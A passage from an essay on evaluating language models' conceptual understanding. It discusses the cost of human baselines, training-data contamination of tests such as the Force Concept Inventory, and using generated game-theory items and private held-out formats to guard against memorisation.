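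The comparison with people costs more. Steyvers and colleagues paid participants about 12 dollars an hour, so testing 100 people for an hour each would cost about 1,200 dollars, and people who already know some game theory would expect higher pay. Concepts without a clear rule are even harder to test, because no program can check, for example, whether a Reddit post shows naive cynicism.

A more serious objection is that developers can train a model to pass any test they know about, either deliberately or by accident when the test ends up in the training data. According to Cho, chatbots now score near the maximum on the Force Concept Inventory. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of this comes from understanding forces and how much from three decades of published discussion of the questions.

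Testers can make memorising pointless by publishing a program that generates test items instead of a fixed set of items. With whole-number payoffs from 1 to 9, there are 9⁸, or about 43 million, games with two players and two strategies each, and far more with three strategies. A developer could still train a model on millions of them. If the model then did well on all six tasks with new games, it would have learned a method that works beyond its training examples, as teachers hope students will from exercises.

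But the method might work only for tables of numbers. Testers should keep some formats private, such as games described in words or games with three players, and test both people and the model on them. If people do almost as well in the new format and the model does much worse, its earlier score probably depended on the familiar layout. Developers may learn about the private formats once they have been used, so testers will need new ones for the next round.
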